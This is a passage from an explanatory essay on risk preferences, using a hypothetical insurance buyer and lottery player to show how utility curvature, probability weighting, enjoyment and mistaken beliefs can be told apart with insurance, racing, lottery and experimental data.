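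Barseghyan and colleagues prove that one can work out both the weight and the bend from what a person would pay for two levels of cover, as long as a single number describes how sharply her utility curve bends. The proof also holds if the weight is really a belief. But the result depends on the restriction on the curve. If Ruth counted the first few dollars of any loss at face value and each further dollar as about $1.25, half the cover would be worth about $31.25 to her in the curve model too.

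The difference matters in practice, for example when a regulator who has seen only sales of full cover might want to require a deductible. In an example from Barseghyan and colleagues, a curve model and a weighting model both fit those sales, but the curve model predicts more demand for policies with a deductible.

Lottery sales have the same problem. Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2021), in *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, compare how buyers respond to $1 off the price of a ticket with how they respond to a larger prize that adds $1 to its expected value. In their model, the second response divided by the first equals

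(decision weight ÷ probability) × (value of an extra dollar to a winner ÷ value of an extra dollar now).

For Ruth, raising the prize from $1,000 to $2,000 adds $1 to the expected value. In the weighting model, the larger prize is worth another $2.10 to her, so the ratio of added worth to added expected value is 2.1. The ratio would also be 2.1 if she used the true chance and an extra dollar were worth 2.1 times as much to her after a win. A ratio above 1 rules out a concave utility curve with true probabilities, but we can't tell from sales data of this kind how much of the 2.1 comes from the curve and how much from the probability weight.

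The enjoyment model can produce the same ratio. If Ruth's pleasure is a fixed $1.20, the larger prize is worth only $1 more to her. But she may enjoy dreaming about a large prize more than a small one. If her pleasure is worth $1.10 for every $1,000 of prize money, the larger prize is again worth $2.10 more, and the enjoyment model makes the same predictions about prizes as the weighting model. So does a model in which she knows the odds but expects a win to make her 2.1 times as happy as it would.

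### Changing which loss is worst

Probability weighting and false beliefs can predict different choices when a gamble has more than two outcomes. Barseghyan and colleagues suggest looking for choices that change how the outcomes rank. In rank-dependent theories, the weight on a fire depends on whether it would be the worst thing to happen that year, but a false belief about the chance of a fire does not.

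Suppose Ruth insures her home and her car separately and has a 5% chance of making a claim on each in a given year. She ignores the chance of claiming on both in the same year, so she considers three outcomes: paying the home deductible, paying the car deductible, or paying neither. Her car deductible is $500, and she is choosing her home deductible. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume she values every dollar equally.

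The 1992 formula for losses gives a 5% chance a weight of 0.111 and a 10% chance a weight of 0.170. The worse claim therefore has a weight of 0.111, and the milder claim has a weight of 0.170 − 0.111 = 0.059.

| | Home deductible above $500 | Home deductible below $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Worse claim | Home | Car |
| Weight on a home claim, if weights depend on rank | 0.111 | 0.059 |
| Weight on a home claim, if Ruth thinks its chance is 11.1% | 0.111 | 0.111 |
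| Value of $100 off the home deductible, if weights depend on rank | $11.10 | $5.90 |
| Value of $100 off the home deductible, if she has the false belief | $11.10 | $11.10 |

If the insurer charges $8 for each $100 off a deductible, someone who weights by rank will cut her home deductible to $500 and stop, while someone with the false belief will cut it as far as she can. Weighting by rank draws people towards equal deductibles because the weighting curve flattens after its steep start, so a 10% chance gets less than twice the weight of a 5% chance. If weights were always proportional to probabilities, the ranking would make no difference.

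Barseghyan and colleagues tested the idea by simulating two populations of 5,000 customers, one with false beliefs and the other with rank-dependent weights. Each customer chose one of four deductibles on each of two policies. The correlation between a customer's two deductibles was 0.05 with false beliefs and 0.70 with rank-dependent weights. Even when they fitted the belief model as closely as possible to the second population, it produced a correlation of only 0.03.

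The simulation shows that the method works if people choose as the models assume. Real customers may pick $500 twice because an agent suggested it or because they find it easier to remember. They may also think about one policy at a time, in which case each choice has only two outcomes and the ranking never changes. In their main study of insurance customers, *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2011), the same four economists assume that a household treats its deductible choices as independent decisions.

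The strategy also works only if rank matters. If Bernheim and Sprenger are right that it hardly does, a home claim has the same weight, 0.111, on both sides of $500, just as it would with a false belief. Wakker disputes their finding in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, arguing that their experiments captured well-known heuristics rather than genuine preferences.

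### When loss aversion looks like weighting

Loss aversion in its original form can't explain why people pay to lower a deductible, because it measures gains and losses from present wealth, and the premium and the deductible are both losses. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a version in which people compare the outcome with what their choice led them to expect.

Suppose Ruth has a $1,000 deductible and a 5% chance of a claim, and every dollar counts the same apart from these comparisons.

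1. On average, she pays $50 of deductible a year.
2. If she makes a claim, she feels a $1,000 loss compared with the 95% chance that she wouldn't have had to. Together, these have a probability of 5% × 95%, or 4.75%.
3. If she doesn't make a claim, she feels a $1,000 gain compared with the 5% chance that she would have. This also comes to 4.75%.
4. Suppose each dollar of felt loss hurts her by $1 more than a dollar of felt gain pleases her. The gains then fail to cancel the losses by 4.75% of $1,000, or $47.50.
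5. The deductible is as bad for her as losing $97.50 for certain.

Someone with no loss aversion who gave a 5% chance a weight of 0.0975 would feel the same way about it. In general, this kind of loss aversion has the same effect as giving a chance *p* a weight of *p*[1 + *Λ*(1 − *p*)], where *Λ* measures how much more losses count than gains (1 in the example).

Loss aversion alone still makes a distinctive prediction. When *Λ* is 1, doubling the chance of a claim from 5% to 10% raises the apparent weight from 0.0975 to 0.19, whereas under the 1992 formula the weight rises only from 0.111 to 0.170. But a person may be loss averse and also weight probabilities unevenly. If *Λ* is 0.5, a weight of about 0.0665 on the 5% chance again produces an apparent weight of 0.0975. If the weighting curve can take any shape, then for any moderate *Λ* we can find a curve that reproduces her choices at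 every probability.

Gambles with more outcomes don't help to tell loss aversion and rank-dependent weighting apart. *Appendix to Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2016) proves that many different mixtures of the two assign exactly the same utility to any given gamble, however many outcomes it has. The proof assumes that people use the same distorted weights when they value a gamble and when they compare what happened with what might have happened. This is plausible, but a person could in principle distort the weights only when valuing the gamble.

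Adding a third prize can separate both of these from fear of disappointment. In David Bell's 1985 theory, an outcome disappoints when it is worse than the gamble's expected utility. With two outcomes, his formula is the same as that for loss aversion. A gamble with equal chances of $0, $45 and $99 has an expected value of $48, so $45 is a disappointment. If we raise the middle prize to $54, the expected value becomes $51 and the middle prize no longer disappoints, so Bell's theory gives it less weight. A theory that weights prizes only by rank gives it the same weight as before, because it is still the middle prize.

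### Changing one thing at a time

Each test below uses the four models in the first table and changes one feature of Ruth's situation. The dollar figures are the most she would then pay.

| Change | Curve | Weighting | Enjoyment | Belief | What we have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated odds:** show her the true chances | Buys both | Buys both | Buys both | Buys neither (insurance $50, ticket $1) | She believes the figures and uses them |
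| **Prize:** double it to $2,000 | Above $2.10; how far depends on the curve | $4.20 | $3.20 | $4.20 | A bigger prize doesn't change her pleasure or her idea of the odds |
| **Probability:** cut the chance of the $5,000 loss to 0.1% | $6.25 | $10.50 | $17.00 | $10.50, if she thinks it is 0.21% | She weights a 0.1% chance of a loss like a 0.1% chance of a gain, and her comfort stays at $12 |
| **Wealth:** give her $5,000 | Either purchase may change | No change | No change | No change | Her curve depends on total wealth, not on gains and losses from what she is used to |
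| **Timing:** draw the winner at once instead of on Saturday | $2.10 | $2.10 | $1.00 | $2.10 | All her pleasure comes from the wait, and the prize arrives on the same day either way |
| **Play:** have a computer pick and check her numbers | $2.10 | $2.10 | $1.00 | $2.10 | All her pleasure comes from playing, and she doesn't think her own numbers are luckier |

Of these tests, only stating the odds reliably separates weighting from false belief. Changing the probability might also separate them, but only if we know what Ruth believes about the new probability.

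Several explanations may also apply to her at once. Suppose the most she would pay for the ticket drops from $2.10 to $1.60 when she sees the true odds, so her false belief had added 50 cents. The $1.60 is still 60 cents more than the ticket's expected value of $1, and that difference could come from probability weighting, pleasure or the shape of her utility curve. Holding the draw sooner would show how much of the 60 cents came from looking forward to Saturday.

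Even if the pleasure of gambling and the curvature of utility play no part, the choices she makes after seeing the odds may not reveal a stable weighting of chances. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) models people who find it hard to compare a gamble with a list of certain sums, and this difficulty alone makes them seem to overweight small chances. The apparent weighting can reverse if a researcher instead fixes the certain sum and asks what chance of the prize would be equally good.

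Ruth could therefore answer the question in both directions. If she knows the odds and gives a 0.1% chance a weight of 0.0021, she should find a 0.1% chance of $1,000 as good as $2.10 for certain. She should also answer 0.1% when asked what chance of $1,000 is as good as a certain $2.10. If she says 0.3% instead, a fixed weight can't explain both answers.

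## What has market data been able to tell apart?

Ruth's two purchases fit so many explanations partly because nothing about them changes. In real markets, premiums, risks and prizes often change for reasons unrelated to what buyers want, and economists have used these changes to test the explanations. The results are strong evidence that a concave utility curve is not the only cause of low deductibles, and that a concave curve with true probabilities does not explain lottery sales. They provide much less evidence about whether people misjudge small chances, knowingly give them extra weight, or enjoy their tickets and policies.

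### Three deductibles per household

In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan and colleagues used a large American insurer's records to study 4,170 households that had first bought both car and home insurance from the company in the same year, either 2005 or 2006. Each household had chosen three deductibles: one for collisions, one for other losses to the car, such as theft or broken glass (comprehensive cover), and one for the home. The study used only these first choices because people may renew a policy without reconsidering it.

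Many of the households paid much more for extra cover than it would pay back on average. Cutting the comprehensive deductible from $500 to $250 cost an average of $30 a year. The average chance of a claim was 2.1%, so the extra $250 of cover would pay back only about $5 a year. More than half the households still chose a comprehensive deductible of $250 or less.

To find out why, an economist needs prices and risks that differ for reasons unrelated to people's attitudes to risk. The insurer set premiums using a formula that included factors such as the household's location and various discounts. Barseghyan and colleagues estimated each household's chance of a claim from its characteristics and claims history, using over a million yearly records for cars and over a million for homes. The average estimated chance was 6.9% for collision cover and 8.4% for home cover.

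Each menu had at least three deductibles, so differences in premiums help separate the utility curve from the decision weight, just as a second level of cover would for Ruth. Differences in risk then show how the weight changes with the chance of a claim.

The table compares the estimated weights with those from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula for losses.

| Chance of a claim | Weight estimated from deductibles | Weight under the 1992 formula |
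|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 7.5% | 13.5% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 17.0% |

The agreement is striking, given that the 1992 parameters came from 25 graduate students. But the weights from the insurance data rise more slowly than the 1992 weights, and they seem to approach 6% or 7%, rather than zero, as the chance of a claim nears zero. Few households had a chance below 1%, so the curve is unreliable in that range.

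A concave utility curve could explain the average household's choices without weights, but it does badly at explaining how choices change with risk. The next table shows the most a household would pay to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500, under the best-fitting model of each kind.

| Chance of a claim | Expected saving | Curve alone | Curve and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10.00 | $34 | $57 |
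| 5% | $25.00 | $75 | $75 |
| 10% | $50.00 | $131 | $104 |
| 12.5% | $62.50 | $154 | $114 |

The riskiest household in the table would pay more than four times as much as the safest with the curve alone, but only twice as much with weights, which is closer to how people behaved.

The curve-only estimate also has the problem Rabin identified. On an exponential curve with the same bend, a household would refuse any coin toss that could lose it $54, however much it could win. Adding the weights raises that loss to about $1,080, which is still hard to believe. When Barseghyan and colleagues measured curvature relative to wealth instead, they got slightly larger weights and an average relative risk aversion of 0.2 to 0.4, well below the conventional 1. So the conclusion that something raises the weight on small losses is much better supported than any particular estimate of the curve.

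Kőszegi and Rabin's form of loss aversion can't explain the weights by itself. If it is strong enough to give a 2% chance a weight of 8.3%, it gives a 10% chance a weight of about 39%, far above the estimated 15.6%. It could still contribute alongside probability weighting.

These results depend on the assumptions that households treat their three deductibles as separate decisions, ignore the possibility of a second claim under the same coverage, and don't become more careful when they have a higher deductible. Barseghyan and colleagues tested the last assumption by re-estimating claim rates without the households that had high deductibles, and the predicted chances of a claim barely changed. They also had to allow for a good deal of randomness in households' choices. In simulations, it changed about half of the choices, though usually by only one step on the menu.

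The most important assumption is that each household knows its chance of a claim. Without it, the estimated weights could reflect false beliefs, and Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish such beliefs from probability weighting. They point out that the difference is irrelevant to predicting simple deductible choices but matters for policy. There is a good argument for informing people who misjudge their risks, but there may be none for informing people who know the risks and weight them differently.

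Peace of mind could also explain the results, although it isn't in the model. All four estimated weights are close to the true chance of a claim plus six percentage points. Suppose a household uses the true chances, values every dollar equally, and gets 6 cents' worth of comfort a year from each dollar it takes off its deductible. Halving a $1,000 deductible would give it $30 worth of comfort a year, however likely a claim was, and it would make much the same choices as these households did.

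The flood-insurance study, *Small and Large Stakes Preferences*, checks the curve in a different way, because buyers chose the total amount of cover as well as the deductible. Their deductibles implied relative risk aversion of over 100. At that level, a household that lost half its wealth would value the next dollar about 10^30 times as much, so it should pay almost anything to avoid a large uncovered loss. Yet 23% of households bought too little cover to replace their homes.

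Some households may have wanted more cover than they could buy. Even so, one smooth utility curve over total wealth is very unlikely to explain both choices. A household that overweights or overestimates the chance of a flood could want a low deductible without having such an extreme curve, but we can't tell from this comparison which it is doing.

### Betting on two horses at once

Racing bettors usually get worse value from outsiders than from favourites. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias and have two standard explanations for it. Bettors may love risk, which means their utility curve is convex, or they may overestimate outsiders' chances.

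Bets on a single winner can't separate these explanations. Suppose a winning bet pays back $4.50 per dollar on horses with a 20% chance of winning and $18 on horses with a 4% chance. Fair payouts would be $5 and $25. A convex utility curve can explain both payouts if $4.50 is worth five times as much as $1, and $18 is worth 25 times as much as $1. The payouts can be explained equally well if bettors value money linearly but treat a 20% chance as 22.2% and a 4% chance as 5.6%.

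In 2010 the economists Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers used compound bets to test one explanation against the other. An exacta, for example, pays only if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order. If horse A has a 20% chance of winning, and horse B has a 20% chance of coming second when A wins, an exacta on A then B has a 4% chance of paying out.

- If bettors love risk and use the true chances, they will treat the exacta like any other 4% bet and accept a payout of $18.
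- If they value every dollar equally but treat each 20% chance as 22.2%, they will think the exacta has a 4.9% chance. They will want a payout of $20.25.

Barseghyan and colleagues report Snowberg and Wolfers's finding that a model with only probability weighting fitted American racing data better than one with only utility curvature. This is evidence against love of risk as the full explanation, but it depends on how bettors combine chances. If they first worked out that the exacta had a 4% chance and then treated that as 5.6%, they would also accept $18, and the two explanations would again predict the same price.

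The test also doesn't separate probability weighting from false belief. A bettor could know that a horse has a 20% chance and still give it a weight of 22.2%, which would not be one of the "misperceptions" in the title of Snowberg and Wolfers's paper. The test doesn't rule out enjoyment either. A bettor might accept poor odds on an outsider because it is more exciting to cheer for, and she might find an exacta exciting for other reasons.

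Racing odds are also hard to interpret because they combine the bets of everyone at the track. Snowberg and Wolfers had to treat bettors as one typical person, but a minority with strange beliefs about long shots might be enough to move the odds. Barseghyan and colleagues cite a study of British races that found little sign of probability weighting, and two later studies of American races that allowed for differences between bettors and found evidence consistent with it.

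### When the jackpot rolls over

Lotteries have an advantage over racing for this kind of research because chance changes the prize. If nobody wins the jackpot in Mega Millions or Powerball, the two big American games, the money rolls over to the next draw. Two draws with the same ticket sales can be followed by very different jackpots because somebody won one and nobody won the other.

Lockwood and colleagues used these accidents to measure how buyers respond to the jackpot. Organisers base the advertised jackpot partly on the sales they expect, so simply comparing jackpots with sales wouldn't isolate that response. The researchers used only the part of each change in the jackpot that came from whether someone had happened to win the previous draw. Their data covered 2,035 draws between June 2010 and February 2020.

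In California the second prize rolls over too, because state law doesn't allow a fixed prize. In 2014 Powerball's second prize there ranged from $183,000 to $7.7 million. Lockwood and colleagues measured the response to price using the two occasions when a game raised its ticket price from $1 to $2: Powerball in 2012 and Mega Millions in 2017.

In their May 2023 manuscript, Lockwood and colleagues found that the logarithm of sales changed by about 1.7 per dollar of the jackpot's expected value, about −0.5 per dollar of the ticket price and close to zero per dollar of the second prize's expected value. Adding 10 cents to the jackpot's expected value therefore raises sales by about 19%, while taking 10 cents off the price raises them by only about 5%. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, they also report a strong response to the jackpot, a weaker one to price and none to the second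 prize.

Suppose the state can either lower the ticket price or raise the jackpot. As with Ruth's larger prize, the ratio of the responses to these two changes depends on both the decision weight and the value of an extra dollar to a winner.

1. It lowers the price by one cent. Each ticket becomes one cent better for the buyer, and sales rise by the price response times one cent.
2. It instead raises the jackpot by enough to add one cent to the expected value. If the chance of winning is *p*, the jackpot must rise by 1/*p* cents.
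3. An extra dollar may be worth less to a winner than it is to her now. Call its relative value *m*. If the buyer gives the jackpot a weight of *W*, the larger jackpot makes the ticket better by *W* × *m* × 1/*p* cents.
4. It therefore has the same effect on sales as a price cut of (*W*/*p*) × *m* cents.

Dividing the response to the prize by the response to the price, and ignoring the minus sign, gives

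prize response ÷ price response = (*W*/*p*) × *m*.

For the jackpot, the ratio is about 3.4. An extra dollar should be worth less to someone who has just won tens of millions, so *m* is below 1 on any concave curve, and the weight must be more than 3.4 times the probability. Ordinary risk aversion with true probabilities therefore can't explain these sales.

The size of the overweighting depends on the curve assumed for the value of money. Lockwood and colleagues assume a logarithmic curve, on which a jackpot winner values an extra dollar only about a 65th as much as she did before winning. This gives a weight 221 times the probability, so a chance of 1 in 292 million has the same weight as a true chance of about 1 in 1.3 million. With a straight line, the weight would be only 3.4 times the probability. There would be no overweighting if an extra dollar were worth 3.4 times as much to a winner,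 as it might be on a very convex curve. Lockwood and colleagues exclude convex curves because they think most of the other evidence is against such curves. That is reasonable, but it means the figure of 221 comes largely from an assumption about the value of money to rich people.

The price response is also less certain than the jackpot response, because it comes from only two price increases, one for Powerball and one for Mega Millions. Both games changed their prizes at the same time, so Lockwood and colleagues had to subtract the effect of the larger jackpots, and they assumed that the changes to smaller prizes didn't affect sales. But the two estimates were fairly similar, −0.59 for Powerball and −0.44 for Mega Millions, and sales of other games didn't jump when the prices went up.

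### Why the second prize hardly matters

Buyers' weak response to the second prize is a problem for the usual weighting formulas, which all give extra weight to a chance of 1 in 12 million. With a concave curve, an extra dollar is also worth more to a second-prize winner than to a jackpot winner. Together, the extra weight and the concave curve imply that buyers should respond more to the second prize than to the jackpot.

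Lockwood and colleagues fit the results with a different rule. The jackpot gets a fixed extra weight because it is possible, and every prize, including the jackpot, also gets a weight equal to 35% of its probability. The jackpot's extra weight is less than one in a million, but that is far larger than the chance of winning it.

This rule also fits evidence from lottery sales. Mega Millions in 2013 and Powerball in 2015 made their jackpots much harder to win without changing the ticket price. If buyers cared about the jackpot's expected value, the longer odds should have offset much of the appeal of larger jackpots. But sales were higher than expected value alone would predict, and jackpot size explained them well. Buyers seem to have noticed the jackpot and paid little attention to the odds.

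Players may also not have noticed the second prize. Lottery organisers advertise the jackpot on billboards, and large jackpots make the news. A Californian who wanted to know the next second prize had to look up the last one, check whether anyone had won it, and guess how much sales would add. If hardly anyone did this, we would find no response to the second prize even if people cared about it as much as expected utility theory implies. A better test would be to advertise the second prize for some draws and not for others.

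### Bias or taste

Even if 221 is the right number, it is only the weight that the jackpot has in people's choices. Suppose a buyer with the correct odds and no special pleasure from playing would value her chance at the jackpot at 1 cent, and Ruth acts as though it were worth $2.21. She could have any of these reasons:

- She thinks she is 221 times as likely to win as she really is.
- She knows the odds and gets $2.20 worth of pleasure from imagining a win.
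- She expects a jackpot to make her 221 times as happy as it would.
- She gets $1.10 worth of pleasure from imagining a win, but she counts pleasure today at twice the value of what she could buy later with the money.

If the pleasure grows in proportion to what the jackpot is worth to her, all four versions of Ruth respond to jackpots and prices the same way. Yet the benefit they get from the ticket's jackpot differs: it is worth only one cent to the first and third versions, $2.21 to the second and $1.11 to the fourth.

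Lockwood and colleagues therefore ran a survey. In April 2020 they asked a nationally representative panel of Americans how much they spent on lotteries, and 2,879 people gave usable responses. They also measured six possible sources of bias:

- whether people felt they played the lottery too much
- financial literacy
- mistakes about statistics, such as thinking that heads is due after a run of tails
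- whether people expected to do better than the average player
- what share of ticket money they thought lotteries paid out in prizes
- how much happier they thought an extra $100,000 would make someone

The survey also asked about enjoyment, including whether people liked thinking about what life would be like if they won. Lockwood and colleagues fitted an equation that predicted spending from the measures of bias, holding constant enjoyment, attitudes to risk, income, education and other characteristics.

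Suppose someone spends $15 a month on lottery tickets and is one standard deviation worse than the unbiased standard on each of self-control, financial literacy and statistics. The equation predicts that he would spend about $8.70 if he met all three standards. Lockwood and colleagues set all six measures to their unbiased values for everyone in the survey, and total predicted spending fell by 43%. For financial literacy and statistics, the unbiased values were the best scores in the sample.

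The average person thought that lotteries paid out 29% of their revenue in prizes, when the true figure was 60%. Unlike the other corrections, correcting this belief would raise predicted spending, by about a tenth. This counts against the idea that most players buy tickets because they think lotteries are good value, but it doesn't show that people underestimate their chance of winning the jackpot.

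### Why the 43% may be wrong

The 43% is predicted from differences between people. It would be the effect of removing their biases only if those biases caused the differences in spending, and Lockwood and colleagues warn they can't establish this.

The self-control question, for example, asked whether people played the lottery too little, too much or the right amount. If someone plays a lot because he loves it, the amount he plays may make him more likely to answer "too much", and his answer would then be partly a result of his spending.

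Unmeasured tastes are another problem. When Lockwood and colleagues added the questions about enjoyment and attitudes to risk, the link between bias and spending weakened. Better questions about enjoyment might weaken it further. But a person who overestimates his chances may say the lottery is fun for that reason. Holding his enjoyment constant would then hide some of the effect of his mistake, and the true figure could be higher than 43%.

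Lockwood and colleagues surveyed many of the same people a year later and used the second set of answers to correct for unreliable responses. The total rose only slightly, to 47%, but the link with self-control more than doubled and the one with statistical mistakes almost disappeared. The total therefore looks more reliable than any claim about which bias matters most. It could still be wrong, because the correction doesn't address unmeasured tastes or reverse causation.

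### What the lottery is worth to its players

To judge whether lotteries make people better off, Lockwood and colleagues had to convert the 43% into a measure of how much people overvalue tickets. Based on their estimate of how sales respond to price, raising the price by about $1.09 would reduce sales by 43%. Removing the biases should therefore lower the value of a ticket to a typical buyer by about that much. In their model, bias then accounts for roughly 30% of the gap between the jackpot's decision weight and its true probability.

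They treat the other 70% as genuine preference, mainly anticipation and entertainment. The survey shows that people who enjoy the lottery spend more on it, but they didn't measure the 70% directly. It is what remains after subtracting the estimated effect of six biases, so the effect of any bias the survey missed is counted as preference.

In *Why do people play the lottery*, an article in the Wharton business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, Lockwood says he began the research sceptical of lotteries and became convinced that people really enjoy them. According to the article, most players expressed no regret about buying tickets. This is some evidence of enjoyment, but someone with a false belief about the odds might not regret buying a ticket either.

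The model counts both the value of tickets to buyers, excluding the part due to bias, and the revenue the state can spend on everyone. It gives more weight to money for poorer people. The next table gives the best lottery under three assumptions about bias, all of which fit the same sales. The effective tax is the part of the ticket price left after prizes and running costs, plus the income tax on winnings.

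| Assumed bias | Best ticket price | Best expected value of the jackpot | Best effective tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.41 | $1.06 | −5% |
| As estimated from the survey | $2.78 | $0.75 | 58% |
| Twice as large | $3.80 | $0.44 | 77% |

Actual tickets cost $2, with an effective tax of about 70%. If players have no biases, the state should slightly subsidise the lottery, since poorer people buy more tickets and would gain most. If the survey estimate of players' bias is right, existing lotteries do more good than harm, though a lottery with a higher price and a larger jackpot would do better. If the bias is twice that estimate, the benefit almost disappears, and the people who spend most lose more than they gain.

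The existing lotteries would be harmful overall if the bias were about 2.2 times the estimate, so that it made up about two-thirds of the jackpot's extra weight instead of 30%. We can't confidently rule that out, because the estimate depends heavily on a few survey questions and on what they left out.

Lockwood told Knowledge at Wharton that he would "probably leave" lotteries "in place" but would like to help people who overspend, for example by limiting how many tickets they can buy. A monthly limit would still let occasional players enjoy a ticket. It would help heavy players who would rather spend less, but it would also restrict people who really enjoy buying a lot of tickets.

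## What can experiments tell apart that market data cannot?

An economist studying a market sees only choices among the policies and tickets on sale, but an experimenter can design the gambles. With the right gambles, we can measure Ruth's utility curve without knowing how she weights probabilities. Experimenters can also show people where their choices conflict with principles they accept, and see what they change. It is much less certain whether the results predict what people buy outside the laboratory.

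### Measuring the curve without knowing the weights

When someone compares a gamble with a certain sum, their answer depends on both their utility curve and the weight they give the gamble's chances. Wakker and Deneffe's *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996) proposes a trade-off method for measuring utility without knowing those weights. The method compares gambles only with other gambles, chosen so that the weights cancel.

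Suppose the prizes depend on whether it rains tomorrow. Ruth gives rain a weight of *W* and no rain a weight of *V*, and we don't know either weight.

1. One gamble pays $200 if it rains and $60 if it doesn't. Another pays more if it rains but only $20 if it doesn't. Ruth says the two are equally good when the second pays $280 for rain.
2. Her answer means that *W* × *u*(280) + *V* × *u*(20) = *W* × *u*(200) + *V* × *u*(60), where *u* is her utility. Rearranging gives *W* × [*u*(280) − *u*(200)] = *V* × [*u*(60) − *u*(20)].
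3. We ask again, starting from $280 instead of $200. This time she needs $380 for rain, so *W* × [*u*(380) − *u*(280)] = *V* × [*u*(60) − *u*(20)].
4. The right-hand sides are the same, so the left-hand sides must be equal too. Dividing both by *W* leaves *u*(280) − *u*(200) = *u*(380) − *u*(280).

Going from $200 to $280 is therefore worth as much to Ruth as going from $280 to $380. The second step is larger, so her curve is concave over this range. A third question would start from $380, and we can continue until we have covered the sums that interest us.

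The method works without knowing *W* or *V*. They could be true probabilities, distorted ones or false beliefs about the weather, as long as they stay the same from one question to the next. Rain always brings the better prize, so the method also works if the weights depend on how the prizes rank. A fixed pleasure in gambling would cancel out too.

The method could therefore separate the curve model of Ruth's two purchases from the other three models. If an extra dollar becomes more valuable to her as she gets richer, her steps should shrink. In the weighting, enjoyment and belief models, every dollar counts the same, so her steps should be equal. But the method can't separate those three models from one another, because it cancels the features that distinguish them.

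Wakker and Deneffe asked researchers and students to imagine investments whose returns depended on which of two candidates won a foreign election, without giving probabilities. Starting from 100,000 guilders (about $57,000 at the time), the 23 students whose answers they kept gave averages of about 307,000, 540,000, 822,000 and 1,133,000. The steps grew from 207,000 to 311,000 guilders. These sums are large enough to change someone's social class, unlike the few cents at stake in Mosteller and Nogee's poker-dice game, and the averages show no sign of the convex stretch that Friedman and Savage proposed. Some individuals could still have one, though, and the payoffs were hypothetical.

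In another experiment, 41 people made hypothetical choices between operations that would leave them with different numbers of years to live. According to their trade-off answers, 17.0 years was, on average, halfway in utility between 6 and 31.5 years. When the same people compared guaranteed lifespans with even chances of a shorter or longer one, the halfway point was 15.2 years. Wakker and Deneffe also asked 20 of them what chance of the longest lifespan, with 6 years otherwise, would be as good as a guarantee of their halfway lifespan. Under expected utility, the answer should be 50%, but the average was 70%. Much of what looks like a sharply bent utility curve in such questions must therefore come from how people treat probabilities or certainty.

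In the trade-off method, each answer becomes part of the next question, so an early error affects all the later ones. Using real money is also awkward, because a participant who noticed how the questions were linked could exaggerate her first answer to get better prizes later.

### A map of two-outcome lotteries

Most of the evidence for probability weighting comes from asking people to compare gambles with certain sums. Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026), in *What Do We Really Know About Risk Preferences for Binary Lotteries?*, tested whether the pattern holds when both options are risky. They asked 800 people online to compare a chance of $30 with a larger chance of a smaller prize. For example, how large must a prize be for a 50% chance of it to be as good as a 5% chance of $30? An answer of $3 makes the expected values equal, and anyone who gives a higher answer likes the 5% chance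 more than its expected value warrants.

Each person answered 25 such questions, five of them twice. Across all participants, the questions covered 189 combinations of chances, with about 127 answers for each. The next table shows some of the average answers, with the figures implied by the 1992 version of prospect theory in brackets.

| Chance of $30, as a share of the chance of the smaller prize | Fair answer | Smaller prize is certain | Smaller prize has a 50% chance | Smaller prize has a 1% chance |
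|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3 | $6.33 ($4.44) | $6.86 ($8.01) | $8.69 ($6.53) |
| 50% | $15 | $12.74 ($11.21) | $11.46 ($19.72) | $14.98 ($19.15) |
| 90% | $27 | $20.77 ($20.38) | $20.90 ($27.95) | $20.46 ($28.04) |

Prospect theory predicts well when the smaller prize is certain, but badly in the other two columns. For example, the 1992 weighting curve gives chances of 45% and 50% nearly the same weight, so someone with a 45% chance of $30 should want a 50% chance of almost $28 in exchange. The average participant wanted only a 50% chance of about $21.

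People's choices depended much more on the ratio between the two chances than on the size of the chances. On average, people favoured the $30 when its chance was 10% or 20% of the smaller prize's chance, whether the smaller prize was certain or had only a 1% chance. They favoured the smaller prize when that ratio was 60% or more.

A concave utility curve with true probabilities can't explain this, because it implies that people always favour the more likely prize. The usual weighting curve can't explain it either. If we fit a weighting curve to the questions with a guaranteed prize, assuming that people value every dollar equally, a 10% chance gets a weight of about 17%. If we fit the same formula to all 189 averages, the weight falls below 4%. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Subproportionality and Risk-Tolerance/Risk-Aversion Properties* (Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2025) describes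 a pilot study in which the best-fitting version of prospect theory wrongly predicted whether people would be cautious for 46% of the combinations.

Farres and colleagues explain the pattern with a model called upside potential. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, proposed it after finding that no prominent model could account for their own experiments. In its simplest form, a chance *q* of winning *x* dollars is worth

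*qx* + *q*² × *κ*(*x*).

The first part is the expected value. The second is a bonus for the prospect of winning, where *κ*(*x*) is small for small prizes, rises steeply for medium ones and then levels off. Farres and colleagues fitted a curve on which *κ* is about 0.4 for $3 and close to 300 for both $27 and $30.

- A 10% chance of $30 is worth 3 + 0.01 × 300 = 6. A certain $3 is worth only about 3.4, so the person gambles.
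- A 90% chance of $30 is worth 27 + 0.81 × 300 = 270. A certain $27 is worth about 327, so she takes the certain sum.

If we halve both chances in either comparison, the expected values stay equal and both bonuses fall to a quarter of their previous size. The same option is therefore still preferred, as it was by the average participant.

The model's average predictions were typically within about $1.70 of the average answers, but it does poorly at the smallest chances. The bonus depends on the square of the chance, so it almost disappears when the chance is tiny, and the model predicts an answer close to the fair one. When the smaller prize had a 1% chance and the fair answers were $3 and $27, the fitted model implies answers of about $3.03 and $26.40. The actual averages were $8.69 and $20.46. This is a serious limitation for explaining lottery tickets, since Ruth's has only a 0.1% chance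 of winning.

The participants had little reason to think hard about those questions, though. A 1% chance of $20.46 is worth 20 cents on average, and a 0.9% chance of $30 is worth 27 cents. Only one participant in five was eligible for a bonus, which depended on one randomly chosen question.

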